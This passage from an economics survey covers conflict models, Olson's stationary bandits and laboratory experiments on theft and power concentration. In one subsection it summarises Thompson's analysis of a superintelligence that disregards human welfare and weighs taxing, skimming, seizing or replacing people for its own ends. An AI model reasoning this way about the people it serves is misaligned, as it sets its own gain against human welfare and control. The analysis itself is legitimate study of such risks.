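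Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness (*m*) is low enough. Suppose one side has twice as much land as the other and both devote the same fraction of it to fighting, so the richer side makes twice the effort. If *m* is 0.5, the richer side gets only 1.4 times as much land as its rival in the next round, then 1.2 times, and the sides approach equality. If *m* is 1, the lead doesn't change. If *m* is 2, the lead grows to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1.

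The weaker side can resist by devoting a larger fraction of its land to fighting. When *m* is 2, it must devote 1.4 times the stronger side's fraction to keep a 2-to-1 gap from widening. At 10 to 1 it must devote 3.2 times the fraction, and eventually it runs out of land to commit.

For anarchy to last, decisiveness must be low and every side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. Two equally strong clans may be unable to defeat each other but still use up so much in fighting that neither can feed itself. When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either formless disorder, which he calls "amorphy", or a more organized system such as a hierarchy. A hierarchy with one side at the top comes close to the dominance defined earlier, although a secure ruler may have reasons to take less than it could.

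### Many rivals over time

Most economies have far more than two competitors, and power often builds up over generations. The economist Freddie Papazyan modeled both in *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2024). In each period, family lines compete for a fixed amount of resources, which the winner consumes. They pass their power on to their heirs, and it might consist of weapons, political connections or money for lobbying. Power wears away unless its holder invests in maintaining it. Building it quickly takes disproportionately more investment than building it slowly, so no line can suddenly jump ahead.

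Papazyan uses a contest success function that depends on differences in power instead of ratios. A line's chance of winning is proportional to e^(λ*x*), where *x* is its power and λ measures how much power affects the outcome. With two rivals and λ = 1, the stronger one wins 73 percent of the time, whether their powers are 2 and 1 or 10 and 9. Under the ratio form with *m* = 1, it would win 67 percent of the time in the first case and 53 percent in the second. The difference form also gives a line with no power a small chance of winning.

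If a line wins with probability *q*, a little more power raises its chance at the rate λ × *q* × (1 − *q*). This rate is highest when *q* is one half, because extra power matters most in a close contest. If three lines have chances of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the leader's incentive to add power is 0.24λ, against 0.16λ for each of the others. The leader pulls ahead, which makes catching up even less worthwhile for the others. At 90, 5 and 5 percent, their incentive is below 0.05λ. Eventually it no longer covers the cost of keeping the power they have, and they let it decay, a result called the discouragement effect.

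A society can settle into one of three patterns. If all the lines start out closely matched, they push one another to build power until all reach the maximum and remain equal. If one line starts far enough ahead, the others give up and it becomes a dictator. If several lines are close to one another but well ahead of the rest, they race one another while the rest drop out, and an oligarchy forms.

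Equality becomes harder to maintain as the number of lines grows, because each line gains less from maintaining its power when it has more equally strong rivals. Among *N* equal lines, each wins with probability 1/*N*, so the incentive to maintain power is λ × (*N* − 1)/*N*². If λ is 4 and the last unit of power costs 0.2 to maintain, the incentive is 1 with two lines and 0.21 with 18, which is just enough. With 19 lines it falls below 0.2 and equality breaks down. Oligarchies with too many members fail for the same reason. Small oligarchies and dictatorships can survive in societies of any size, as long as the cap on power is high enough.

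With the same numbers and a constant maintenance cost, a dictator would stop adding power once it won about 95 percent of the contests, at which point it would dominate income. In an oligarchy of ten, each member gets only about a tenth of the income, so power can be highly concentrated in a society without any single actor getting close to half.

Papazyan argues that large societies inevitably end up with a few powerful lines if nobody regulates the competition. But his model also has an outcome in which nobody holds any power and everyone has an equal chance, which he calls trivial because nobody is competing. This outcome may remain stable in very large societies, because the first person to build power among a thousand powerless people gains almost nothing from it (the incentive would be 0.004 in the example above). A society that starts out peaceful need not become an oligarchy, although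 one that has already armed itself might.

The result also assumes that people care mainly about the near future. Papazyan finds that if they are patient enough, the only stable outcome is equality at the maximum level of power, because the benefit of being strong forever outweighs the cost of catching up. Families and political parties might plan that far ahead, but a faction worried about surviving the year probably would not.

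### Two sides or many

Papazyan's model builds on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022), which has only two players, the state and civil society. In a two-sided contest, the leader and the follower have the same incentive to add power, because if one side's chance of winning is *q*, the other's is 1 − *q*. So the discouragement effect alone cannot widen the leader's lead. Acemoglu and Robinson make building power more costly for any side that is still weak, which gives the stronger side its advantage.

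In their model, competition between state and society keeps the two in balance if their initial strengths are close enough. It also makes both stronger. A despot without a serious rival settles for less power than a state that has to keep up with an organized society. Papazyan's dictator also faces little pressure in a small society. In a large one, the dictator has to build more power to keep its position because there are so many powerless people, each with a tiny chance of winning.

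In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013), David Levine and Salvatore Modica model whole societies that gain and lose land through conflict, in which those with more powerful states have the advantage. They predict that when outsiders have little influence, a hegemon tends to emerge, meaning a single society that controls the land, but that strong outsiders can prevent this.

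In one of Levine and Modica's examples, the hegemon has inefficiently high taxes and overpays its officials. A society can therefore win the competition for land while being a poor place to live and perhaps a slow-growing one. Powerful states spread in their model through a kind of natural selection, whether or not anyone planned it, whereas in Hirshleifer's model the poorer side catches up by choosing to fight harder.

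### What happens when the prize grows

Papazyan's economy produces the same amount every period, so the model has limited direct application to a growing one. If the resources at stake doubled while the cost of power stayed the same, the dictator in the earlier example would hold more power and win about 97 percent of the contests instead of 95. But equality could also survive among more lines, because a larger prize gives everyone more reason to keep up. Growth therefore strengthens whichever pattern a society already has, dictatorship or equality. In a real economy, the cost of soldiers and lobbyists would probably rise with the prize, which would weaken both effects.

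In the newer version, *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025), Papazyan lets the total vary with population. More equal arrangements can then survive in large societies if resources grow fast enough with population. As of December 2025, he was still developing a model in which people can accumulate productive capital as well as power, which he hopes will show whether rapid growth can prevent oligarchy. His work therefore cannot yet settle whether an actor does better by investing in factories or in armies.

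Random-exchange models, such as the yard-sale model, include growth but no choices about fighting. Suppose two people hold 90 and 10 and repeatedly bet a fifth of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. If the poorer person wins once and then loses once, his wealth goes from 10 to 12 to 9.6, so he has lost wealth even though he won as often as he lost. Over many tosses, he typically loses about 2 percent of his wealth per bet, and the richer person ends up with nearly everything.

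To offset this, the poorer person's wealth would have to grow about 2 percent faster than the richer person's between bets. This helps explain why favoring the poor slightly was enough to stop wealth from concentrating in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

### Why the models disagree

A side that starts with 70 percent of all resources can have almost any future, depending on the model.

| Model | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
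|---|---|---|
| Sides fight over output, *m* = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Sides fight over output, *m* = 4 | 71% | More than 99% |
| Sides fight over land with equal fractions of it, *m* = 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| Sides fight over land with equal fractions of it, *m* = 2 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| Fair bets of a fifth of the poorer side's wealth | 71%, after one win and then one loss for the poorer side | Nearly 100% |

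Much of the disagreement between these models comes from how the poorer side responds. In Hirshleifer's model, it makes up for its poverty by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. In the exchange models it cannot respond at all, and in Papazyan's it gives up when it falls behind. Each response is plausible in some setting. A peasant army that can live off its enemy's grain has good reason to keep fighting, while a small party that has lost ten elections in a row may sensibly stop spending money on campaigns.

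The models also differ in how much a victory helps the winner later. Captured land gives a side an advantage the next year, but a captured harvest doesn't if the side eats it. That is why an *m* of 2 leads to near-total dominance in a fight over land, while dominance in a fight over output requires an *m* above 3 and a large initial lead. For a real conqueror, an estimate of decisiveness is therefore of little use without an estimate of cumulativity.

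Most of these models leave out alliances, which could also change the outcome. Suppose one actor holds 40 percent of the total and six rivals hold 10 percent each. With *m* at 4, the largest actor would gain relative to any one rival in a separate fight over output. If all six fought together, they would hold 60 percent, and it would be the poorer side. Papazyan names coalitions as a subject for later work. So far, the theory is more informative about what a conqueror can do to divided opponents than about how long they will stay divided.

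## Why a secure taker may hold back

In most of the conflict models, each side takes as much as it can win. But once an actor has won, what it can take next year depends on what its victims go on producing, and they have little reason to plant or build if they expect to lose everything. A taker that feels secure may therefore gain by leaving its victims some of their wealth. The seizure rate *p* then depends on the taker's choice, not just on how well its victims resist.

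### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits and defeat the large force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, noticed that most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continuously while the bandits soon moved on.

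Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued that how much a bandit takes depends on how long he expects to keep taking. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since someone else will probably steal it. A stationary bandit has a monopoly on theft and will face the same victims next year, so he takes only part of each harvest, stops others from stealing, and may even pay for roads. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. He called the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. For example, a ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income gains from public works as long as each coin he spends adds more than three coins to that income.

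A ruler who expects to lose power within a year has the incentives of a roving bandit, because he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. Olson thought this gave subjects reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and to accept hereditary succession even though the king's son is rarely the most talented candidate.

A 2009 military campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo provided an unusually direct test. The army drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing, but the state was too weak to protect them afterwards. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) found that the rebels then began to pillage these villages and continued for four to five years. In a targeted village, the yearly rate of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points and the rate of plundering by 10.

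The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who was wealthy, which looks more like theft than revenge or an attempt at reconquest. The villagers still paid taxes, now informally to state officers, but the amount fell from about $17,900 to $10,600 per village a year. This was only one campaign, but the same group treated the same villages much worse once it could no longer expect to tax them.

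Armed groups in the region also chose where to settle according to what they could tax. In 2000 the price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that armed groups responded by settling at coltan mines, where they protected the miners and taxed the ore. When gold prices rose later, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and sold work permits instead of taxing output, because miners can easily hide gold.

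### How much a secure ruler takes

McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a model in which a ruler chooses a tax rate and a level of spending on public goods. A simple example, not theirs, shows how the tax rate affects revenue. Suppose an economy could produce 100 without taxes, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. At a 20 percent rate, output is 80 and the ruler collects 16. At 80 percent, output is 20 and he again collects 16.

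At a tax rate of *t*, the ruler collects 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*). A small increase in the rate changes this revenue by 100 × (1 − 2*t*) per unit of *t*, which is zero when *t* is one half. The ruler therefore takes half of output, which gives him 25 and leaves his subjects with 25. This total of 50 is half of what they could have produced.

The ruler's best tax rate depends on how strongly people respond to taxation. If output is 100 × (1 − *t*)^*e*, where *t* is the tax rate and *e* is the strength of the response, the ruler collects the most at a rate of 1/(1 + *e*). He takes two thirds of output if *e* is 0.5, but only one third if *e* is 2. Peasants who have to feed their families and have nowhere else to go might keep working under almost any tax. Self-interest alone can therefore stop a secure ruler from taking most of an economy's income, but only when his subjects can easily work less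 or hide what they make.

A ruler who also earns income in the taxed economy has a reason to stop sooner. Suppose he owns a third of the farms and taxes every farm at the same rate. Taxing his own farms gains him nothing, and they produce less because of the tax. If his farms earn a fraction *a* of market income, his total income is

100 × (1 − *t*) × (*t* + *a* × (1 − *t*)).

This is highest when *t* = (1 − 2*a*)/(2 − 2*a*), or at zero if *a* is more than one half.

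| Ruler's share of market income | Best tax rate | Total output | Ruler's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| One fifth | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 |
| One third | 25% | 75 | 37.5 |
| One half | 0% | 100 | 50 |

In every row, the ruler receives exactly half of all income, but as his ownership grows, more of it comes from his farms and less from taxes. A ruler who owns half the economy doesn't tax for his own benefit. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, call a government with a wide enough stake a "super encompassing interest" and say it treats powerless citizens as well as it treats itself.

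This restraint disappears if the ruler can exempt his own farms from the tax. He would then tax everyone else's at 50 percent, however many he owned. Narrow interest groups also have little reason to hold back. Olson calculated that a lobby representing 1 percent of a country's income would keep pushing for transfers to itself until those transfers cost society a hundred times what the lobby gained.

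McGuire and Olson's ruler also faces fewer difficulties than most real rulers. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, acknowledges that in this kind of model the king spends nothing on staying in power and the analysis leaves out time. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, points out that the original model therefore contains no formal argument for the advantage of a long reign. The original model also assumes that subjects believe the ruler's promised tax rate, though no court can hold him to it.

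In Skaperdas's model, subjects can defend themselves against the ruler as well as against bandits. In his example, a population of 100 produces 25 under anarchy, because half the people are bandits and the rest spend half their time on defense. A ruler with a monopoly on protection raises output to 40 but keeps all the extra 15. If he is better than bandits at extracting goods, his subjects spend more effort guarding against him and output falls to 30. He then gets about 15.2, barely more than before, but his share of income rises from 37.5 percent to just over half. He does not want to commit to the lower rate, even though his subjects would be far better off under it.

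Rule by a stationary bandit may be no better than anarchy. *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001) shows that a state whose rulers tax for their own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than banditry would. Protection makes people more productive, but the ruler may raise their taxes by more than they gain. In an earlier version, Moselle and Polak (1997) found the same result for a long-lived king.

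### When several takers share one pool

If a taker has rivals, they may take whatever it leaves behind. *The Voracity Effect* (Tornell and Lane 1999) models an economy with weak institutions, in which several powerful groups can all draw on the country's capital through the government budget. In the model, a windfall, such as a jump in the price of an export, can increase the groups' takings by more than the windfall itself and so reduce growth.

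A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose three groups share a pool of capital that earns 6 percent a year, and each can move what it takes into a private account that earns 4 percent. A group will draw on the pool at a steady, moderate rate only if its return there, after the other groups' takings, is also 4 percent. If that return were higher, the group would leave its money in the pool, and if it were lower, the group would empty the pool as fast as possible. The other two groups must therefore take 2 percent of the pool a year between them. Because this holds for every group, each takes 1 percent. Together they take 3 percent, so the pool grows by 3 percent a year.

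Now a windfall raises the pool's return to 8 percent. The returns are equal again only if each group takes 2 percent, or 6 percent in total. Takings have risen by 3 points in response to a 2-point windfall, so the pool grows by 2 percent instead of 3.

With five groups instead of three, each would take 1 percent after the windfall and the pool would grow by 3 percent. This matches Lane and Tornell's finding that spreading power more widely raises growth. In Skaperdas's model, more rivals make matters worse because rulers have to hire warriors to hold their territory, whereas Lane and Tornell's groups use no resources to compete. If new rulers can enter freely and fighting is effective enough, three eighths of the population in Skaperdas's model become warriors and output falls to its level under anarchy. In both models, though, a sole owner's restraint disappears once others can reach the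 same wealth.

### An acquisitive superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a computer system far more capable than any human. The system gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc. Thompson asks when the system would trade for the zinc or take only part of it, and weakens the humans' position in four stages.

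At first, people can punish the system for stealing, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. If it expects them to punish it, it trades instead. But people will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than the theft itself, so the system can get away with small thefts that are expensive to punish.

In the second stage the system is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control neighboring areas. If it steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival and never return. So it may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that people stay.

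In the third stage, people have nowhere to go. The system still has an encompassing interest in their output, because people who have lost everything will produce less. Thompson calls the moderate option at this stage taxation, though people get nothing in return.

The same condition determines whether the system holds back in the second and third stages. Let *S* be what it gets in the first period by taking everything, and *s* the smaller amount it gets in every later period, after its victims have left or lost their reason to work. *T* is what it gets in each period by taking moderately. The discount factor δ is the value it places today on receiving one unit next period. Moderate taking forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Moderation is at least as good when

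δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss of output from taking everything, and the right side is the immediate gain. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, then δ × 90 must be at least 60, so the taker must value the next period at least two thirds as much as this one. At exactly two thirds, both plans are worth 120.

How patient a taker must be to hold back depends on how long a period lasts, meaning how long victims take to cut production. If they respond within a year, the taker prefers to take everything only if its discount rate is above 50 percent a year. If they need 25 years, a rate above about 1.6 percent a year is enough.

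δ also depends on the taker's security. A ruler who was sure to survive might value next year at 95 percent of this one, but with a 30 percent chance of being overthrown, he values it at only 66.5 percent and takes everything. Victims are also in more danger if they go on working after a complete theft. If *s* were 30 instead of 10, the taker would have to value the next period at 86 percent of this one to hold back.

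In Thompson's final stage, the system has only one opportunity to take, so it has no reason to hold back for the sake of future output. People respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people deliver later. Thompson bases this on the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The system pays if it values later delivery enough. For example, if the zinc is worth 60 and the system could get 30 by ignoring people, it must value later delivery at half its face value or more.

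Thompson presents each stage as worse for people than the last, but successful trade on credit gives them the full gains from trade, which is better than being taxed. Thompson also assumes that, at the trading stage, so powerful a system cannot force people to work. Thompson treats enslavement separately, as another case of encompassing interest. A patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that increased what it could extract from them.

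He concludes that full predation requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail at once. This conclusion holds only if people remain worth keeping.

### Whether victims are worth keeping

Thompson expects a superintelligence to need people's output because of comparative advantage. Even if it is better than people at everything, it has more valuable things to do than make zinc. Suppose an hour of its computing could produce 10 tons of zinc or solve an engineering problem worth 100 tons of zinc to it. For each ton it makes itself, it gives up engineering work worth 10 tons. It does better to let people make the zinc, however slowly, and take some of it.

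Comparative advantage shows how to divide work between people and machines that already exist. It doesn't show that a taker gains by keeping the people alive. Suppose a person makes 5 tons of zinc a year, but the taker could make 8 tons with the land and energy needed to support that person. Even if it took all 5 tons, it would lose 3 tons a year by leaving those resources with the person, so the person's comparative advantage in zinc wouldn't protect them.

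In his article, Olson argued that hunting and gathering tribes had little reason to subjugate one another or keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. Stationary banditry became profitable only when farming produced a large enough surplus.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient system that has no use for anything people make. It would have little reason to steal, but might still ruin people's environment. He suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage, if an agreement were cheap enough to define and enforce. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that doesn't need their goods, or how they would enforce the agreement.

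Victims also lose their protection if the taker can replace them using few resources. Suppose a machine takes 20 tons to build and produces 4 tons a year, net of what it uses to run. A taker that expects to be gone in two years won't build it, but a patient one will, because the machine makes up the 20 tons in five years. In Thompson's condition, patience always favors restraint because the taker has no other source of future output, but patience can favor taking everything once the taker can replace the victims.

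A taker can also be patient without being secure. Thompson argues that a digital system would be patient because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. It could still lose its position to a rival or to its own successor. Skaperdas adds that when victory brings a lasting advantage, rivals who care more about the future fight harder because they have more at stake.

Even a secure ruler may hold his subjects back if prosperity would help them overthrow him. Robinson's *When is a State Predatory?* (1999) models public investment that makes a society more productive but also strengthens people outside the ruling group. In the model, rulers invest too little when power is very valuable to them and the country has rich natural resources. A ruler with an oil field, for example, depends less on his subjects' work and has more to lose if they overthrow him.

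Some rulers have aims other than revenue. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and says the examples of Stalin and Mao cast doubt on this. Olson allows for expensive tastes in military power and prestige, but he assumes that the ruler wants as much revenue as possible to pay for them.

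### Slower taking and larger fortunes

Under Thompson's condition and with the figures above, a taker who seizes everything has 100 after one period, compared with 40 for a moderate taker. After three periods both have taken 120 in total, and after ten the moderate taker has 400 while the one who seizes everything has 190. Restraint can therefore make the taker much richer in the long run.

Holding back has a less favorable effect on the taker's share of the economy than on his wealth. Suppose a raider has a hoard of 20 that earns nothing, and others hold 100, which grows by 3 percent a year if he is moderate. If he seizes everything at once, he has the whole economy of 120, but it never grows again. If he takes 2 percent of the others' wealth a year, he needs about 41 years to accumulate 120. After 50 years he has about 150 out of 315, so he is richer than if he had taken everything but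 holds only 48 percent. His share passes one half after about 59 years and eventually approaches two thirds.

If his own holdings could also grow by 3 percent, he would have no such reason to hold back. A taker gains from restraint when his victims can do something with their wealth that he cannot.

Holding back may also help a ruler by reducing leakage. Skaperdas credits an earlier model by Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh with showing that a ruler who taxes too heavily and spends too little on public goods is more likely to face a successful revolt, and so to have a shorter reign. If a ruler's holdings grow as fast as everyone else's, his share of total wealth levels off at *p*/(*p* + *d*), where *p* is the fraction of others' wealth he takes each year and *d* is the fraction of his own he loses. A harsh ruler who takes 6 percent and loses 6 percent to guards and rebels levels off at one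 half. A milder one who takes 2 percent and loses 1 percent levels off at two thirds, though he needs much longer to get there.

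## Laboratory experiments on taking and concentration

The models so far make assumptions about how people behave when they can take from one another, for example that a poorer side fights harder or that a side with no hope of winning gives up. Economists have tested some of these assumptions in the laboratory. Their subjects, mostly university students, divide tokens between producing, fighting and guarding, then exchange their final holdings for money. Unlike historians of conquest, experimenters can change one rule while keeping the others fixed.

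### Does the poorer side catch up?

The earliest of these experiments tested the paradox of power, the prediction that the poorer side in a conflict improves its position relative to the richer side. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects playing in pairs. Each subject divided an endowment between production, which raised the pair's joint income, and fighting, which raised the subject's share of it. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, and others got a new one at random each round.

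In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) report that partners' incomes were less unequal than their endowments under certain rules for turning effort into results. Subjects also produced less when the rules made fighting more rewarding. Both results fit Hirshleifer's theory, in which the richer side pulls ahead only if conflict is very decisive.

Durham and colleagues compared their subjects' choices with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither partner can do better by changing only their own effort, and with the cooperative outcome, in which the pair earns as much as possible together. The choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium, though somewhat more peaceful. Subjects cooperated more if they kept the same partner, and they were more cooperative in the sixteenth round than over the whole game. A subject who fought less than predicted tended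 to have a partner who did the same. Durham and colleagues took this as a sign that some pairs were learning to cooperate.

So poorer subjects generally fought back, whereas the weaker family lines in Papazyan's model give up. But a two-player game is a weak test of his discouragement effect, which requires several rivals.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues extended the same kind of game and found that repeated play greatly reduced fighting, because some groups made peace, often after heavy fighting at the start. Players had to send costly signals to make peace. When people met only once, destruction of resources by the defeated could also reduce fighting and raise total earnings. In *The Costs of Conflict*, a related experiment, Smith, Houser and Leeson found that cooperation rose by nearly a third when the damage from conflict depended on how heavily the players had armed.

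Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017), in *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, designed two games to isolate the effect of decisiveness between players with unequal resources. In the noisy game, the winner is random, with odds that depend on what each player spends on conflict. In the decisive game, the higher spender always wins, so a player with 100 tokens can guarantee a win over a player with 50 by spending 51. In the noisy game, the richer player would win only about half the time by spending 51 if the poorer player spent all 50.

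### Attack, guard or produce

Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, also let the higher spender win, but both players had equal resources and only one could attack. Their 242 participants played 60 rounds in fixed pairs, and each player received 20 units at the start of each round. If the attacker spent more on attacking than the defender spent on defense, the attacker took everything the defender had left. Otherwise, both kept what they had not spent. In 59 of the 121 pairs, players could also invest in production, which returned 30 units if the investment reached a threshold that varied at random between 9 and 17 units.

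When players could produce, their average spending in rounds when they fought fell from 54 to 38 percent of what they had. But they fought about as often, and attackers won 27 percent of rounds instead of 30, a difference small enough to be chance.

| | Attacker's earnings per round | Defender's earnings per round | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defense only | 15.8 | 7.5 | 68% |
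| With production | 29.9 | 14.5 | 67% |

Reddmann and colleagues conclude that production increased inequality, because the gap between the players' earnings grew from about 8 units to 15. But both players' earnings roughly doubled, so the attacker's share hardly changed. In the equilibrium they calculated, it would have risen from 71 to 75 percent. The stable share is more relevant to dominance than the wider gap, and it resembles the result of the simplest share equation, where growth cancels out.

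The attackers got their two thirds because of their role, since defenders could never strike back. Defenders also had to react to the previous round's attack, which left them less free to plan. They produced successfully in 59 percent of rounds, and attackers in 68 percent.

### When anyone can become a predator

Duffy and Kim ran three sessions with 10 subjects each. In each of 30 rounds, subjects chose to be producers or predators, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on guarding. Predators shared the loot equally. Duffy and Kim made predation 3.4 times as effective as defense. At that ratio, their model predicts that about 77 percent of people become predators, the remaining producers spend 77 percent of their time on guarding, and output falls to about 5 percent of what the group could have made.

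The predators then take 77 percent of all output, but they are also 77 percent of the people, so nobody is richer than anyone else. If predators earned more than producers, producers would switch to predation until both earned the same. Predation that is open to everyone can therefore ruin an economy without concentrating its wealth.

The subjects came fairly close to this prediction. Producers often guarded too little, which drew too many others into predation, though the problem eased over time. In a few rounds of one session, everyone became a predator and nobody produced anything. Most subjects switched roles during the game, so no separate class of predators formed.

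Three other sessions had an eleventh subject, who set the guarding time for all producers and earned whatever a producer earned. Subjects could choose guarding time only in steps of 10 percent, and 80 percent was the lowest level that made predation unprofitable. At that level everyone should produce, and each person should earn almost four times as much as under anarchy. The groups reached this outcome quickly and consistently, although some of the eleventh subjects tried, without much success, to get by with less guarding. Because the eleventh subject earned the same as a producer, these sessions did not test whether a self-interested ruler like Olson's stationary bandit would keep the gains.

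People find it harder to organize protection voluntarily. Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, gave subjects $10 in each of 20 rounds to divide between production, fighting and a fund that made everyone's output harder to steal. When subjects made all three choices at once, theory predicted that nobody would pay into the fund, and almost nobody did. When they chose their contributions first, theory predicted that two players would each pay $3.33 and stop fighting, while four players would each pay $2 and still spend $4 on fighting.

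Subjects who chose first contributed less than predicted, and their contributions fell over time. They still fought less and produced more than the others. Larger groups fought more and produced less than smaller ones.

Most of the conflict models leave out alliances. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* describes an experiment in which subjects could earn, plunder or protect, and in one version could also form groups and pool their resources. Being able to form groups did not make people more cooperative and may have made conflict worse. A conqueror's victims may therefore fail to unite even when nothing prevents it.

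### Conventions against theft

Subjects sometimes stop stealing without guards or a government. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) built a small economy in which people could specialize and trade but could also take one another's goods at no cost. Some groups came to respect property by organizing themselves, recognizing what they could gain from trade, and persuading their members that everyone would be better off without theft. Offering subjects ways to protect their goods privately tended to make outcomes worse. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, the same economists found that subjects with a history of unenforced property rights had more trouble developing long-distance trade.

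*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* describes software agents that followed simple rules, such as returning favors and repeating whatever had worked. The agents matched human behavior when the experimenter protected property, but not when anyone could steal. In five of six sessions, the human subjects invented "mutual taking", in which people let each other take goods as a form of exchange. Once the agents could use this convention too, they adopted it and again behaved like the humans. A simulation of predation can therefore go wrong because its designer left out a response that people would think of.

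Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) saw a similar change in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, where resources arrived unevenly and subjects could give, take or defend them. Many subjects began by taking and moved to voluntary, reciprocal giving, though the instructions never suggested it. Such habits may depend on where subjects live. In an experiment by Matthias Sutter and colleagues, people from countries with more trust or a stronger sense of safety were more likely to refrain from theft at first and put more into production.

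### Power that buys more power

The game in which one player came closest to dominating a group involved no theft. In *Ruling the Roost*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) had 456 students in Singapore compete for "chickens", which stood for positions of power and laid "eggs" that the students exchanged for money at the end. In each of the 30 rounds except the last, groups of six held an election for a newborn chicken. Each chicken lived for five rounds and laid two eggs in each, so from the sixth round onward a group always had five chickens and ten new eggs a round.

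Subjects chose whether to run or to vote, and the computer picked one voter at random to decide the election. In 55 groups, candidates could pledge some of their newly laid eggs to this voter, which Akerlof and colleagues call patronage. The other 21 groups played by the same rules but without patronage, so the comparison isolates the effect of using the income from power to gain more power, a peaceful version of the cumulativity of conquest.

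| | With patronage | Without patronage |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens won by the top player | 49.5% | 20.2% |
| Chickens won by the bottom player | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| Effect of winning a tied election on the chance of winning later ones | +12.8 points | −6.9 points |
| Rounds in which one player owned at least four of the five chickens | 40% | 0% |

When an election was tied, luck decided between two equally popular players, so the winner's later success cannot be due to skill or charm. Small differences between players also grew over time. Players did not know one another's gender, and men and women won about equally often in the early rounds with patronage. But women's win rate relative to men's then fell by 1.3 percent a round, which Akerlof and colleagues attribute to slight differences in style of play that patronage compounded.

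Patronage produced less than the complete dominance that theory predicts. In theory, the winner of the first election can outbid any challenger, so nobody should run against them, and they should collect every later chicken and egg. In practice, "lords", meaning players with at least four chickens, faced a challenger in 87.7 percent of the elections in which they ran. They kept their position for about 10 rounds on average instead of the predicted 25.

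Of these tenures, 69.9 percent ended when the lord ran, made the largest pledge and still lost the vote, and 15.7 percent ended because the lord did not run. When pledges were equal, voters preferred candidates with fewer chickens.

To keep power against opposition, lords also pledged an average of 35 percent of their eggs, although theory predicted that they would pledge none. At that rate, a lord with four chickens who won the election would still keep 5.2 of the ten eggs laid in a round, just over half of the group's income. But few lords lasted the whole game, and the top earner in each group finished with an average of only 35.5 percent of the eggs. Opposition did not always bring more equality, because in 52 percent of the groups that had a lord, another lord replaced the first.

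People usually lose more by opposing a lord outside the laboratory than they did in this experiment. Five eggs were worth one Singapore dollar, so a voter who turned down a typical lord's pledge gave up at most about 70 cents. The lord could not punish that voter, cancel the next election or spend eggs saved from earlier rounds. Akerlof and colleagues also point out that in larger groups, each voter has more reason to take the pledge and leave the opposition to others. The experiment therefore probably understates how far patronage can concentrate power, although the subjects also could not rebel or seize a lord's chickens by force.

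### A prize that grows

The number of eggs was fixed too, at 270 per group over the whole game. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a growing economy. It paired 296 students in China, with one player in each pair as an established power and the other as a rising one. Each pair divided a "pie" of tokens in each of 21 periods. The players shared it equally unless one of them challenged. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the pie, took another 1 percent of it from the challenger, and divided the rest according to the players' strength. The established player's strength fell steadily from 80 percent to 20, while the rising player's rose from 20 to 80.

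The pie grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in one version, shrank from 30,000 to 10,000 in another, and stayed at 20,000 in a third. Purely self-interested players should have fought in 76 percent of periods in every version. The participants fought in 58.4 percent of periods when the pie grew, 67.8 percent when it was constant and 73.7 percent when it shrank. The difference between the growing and constant versions could easily be chance, so the evidence that decline encourages conflict is stronger than the evidence that growth prevents it.

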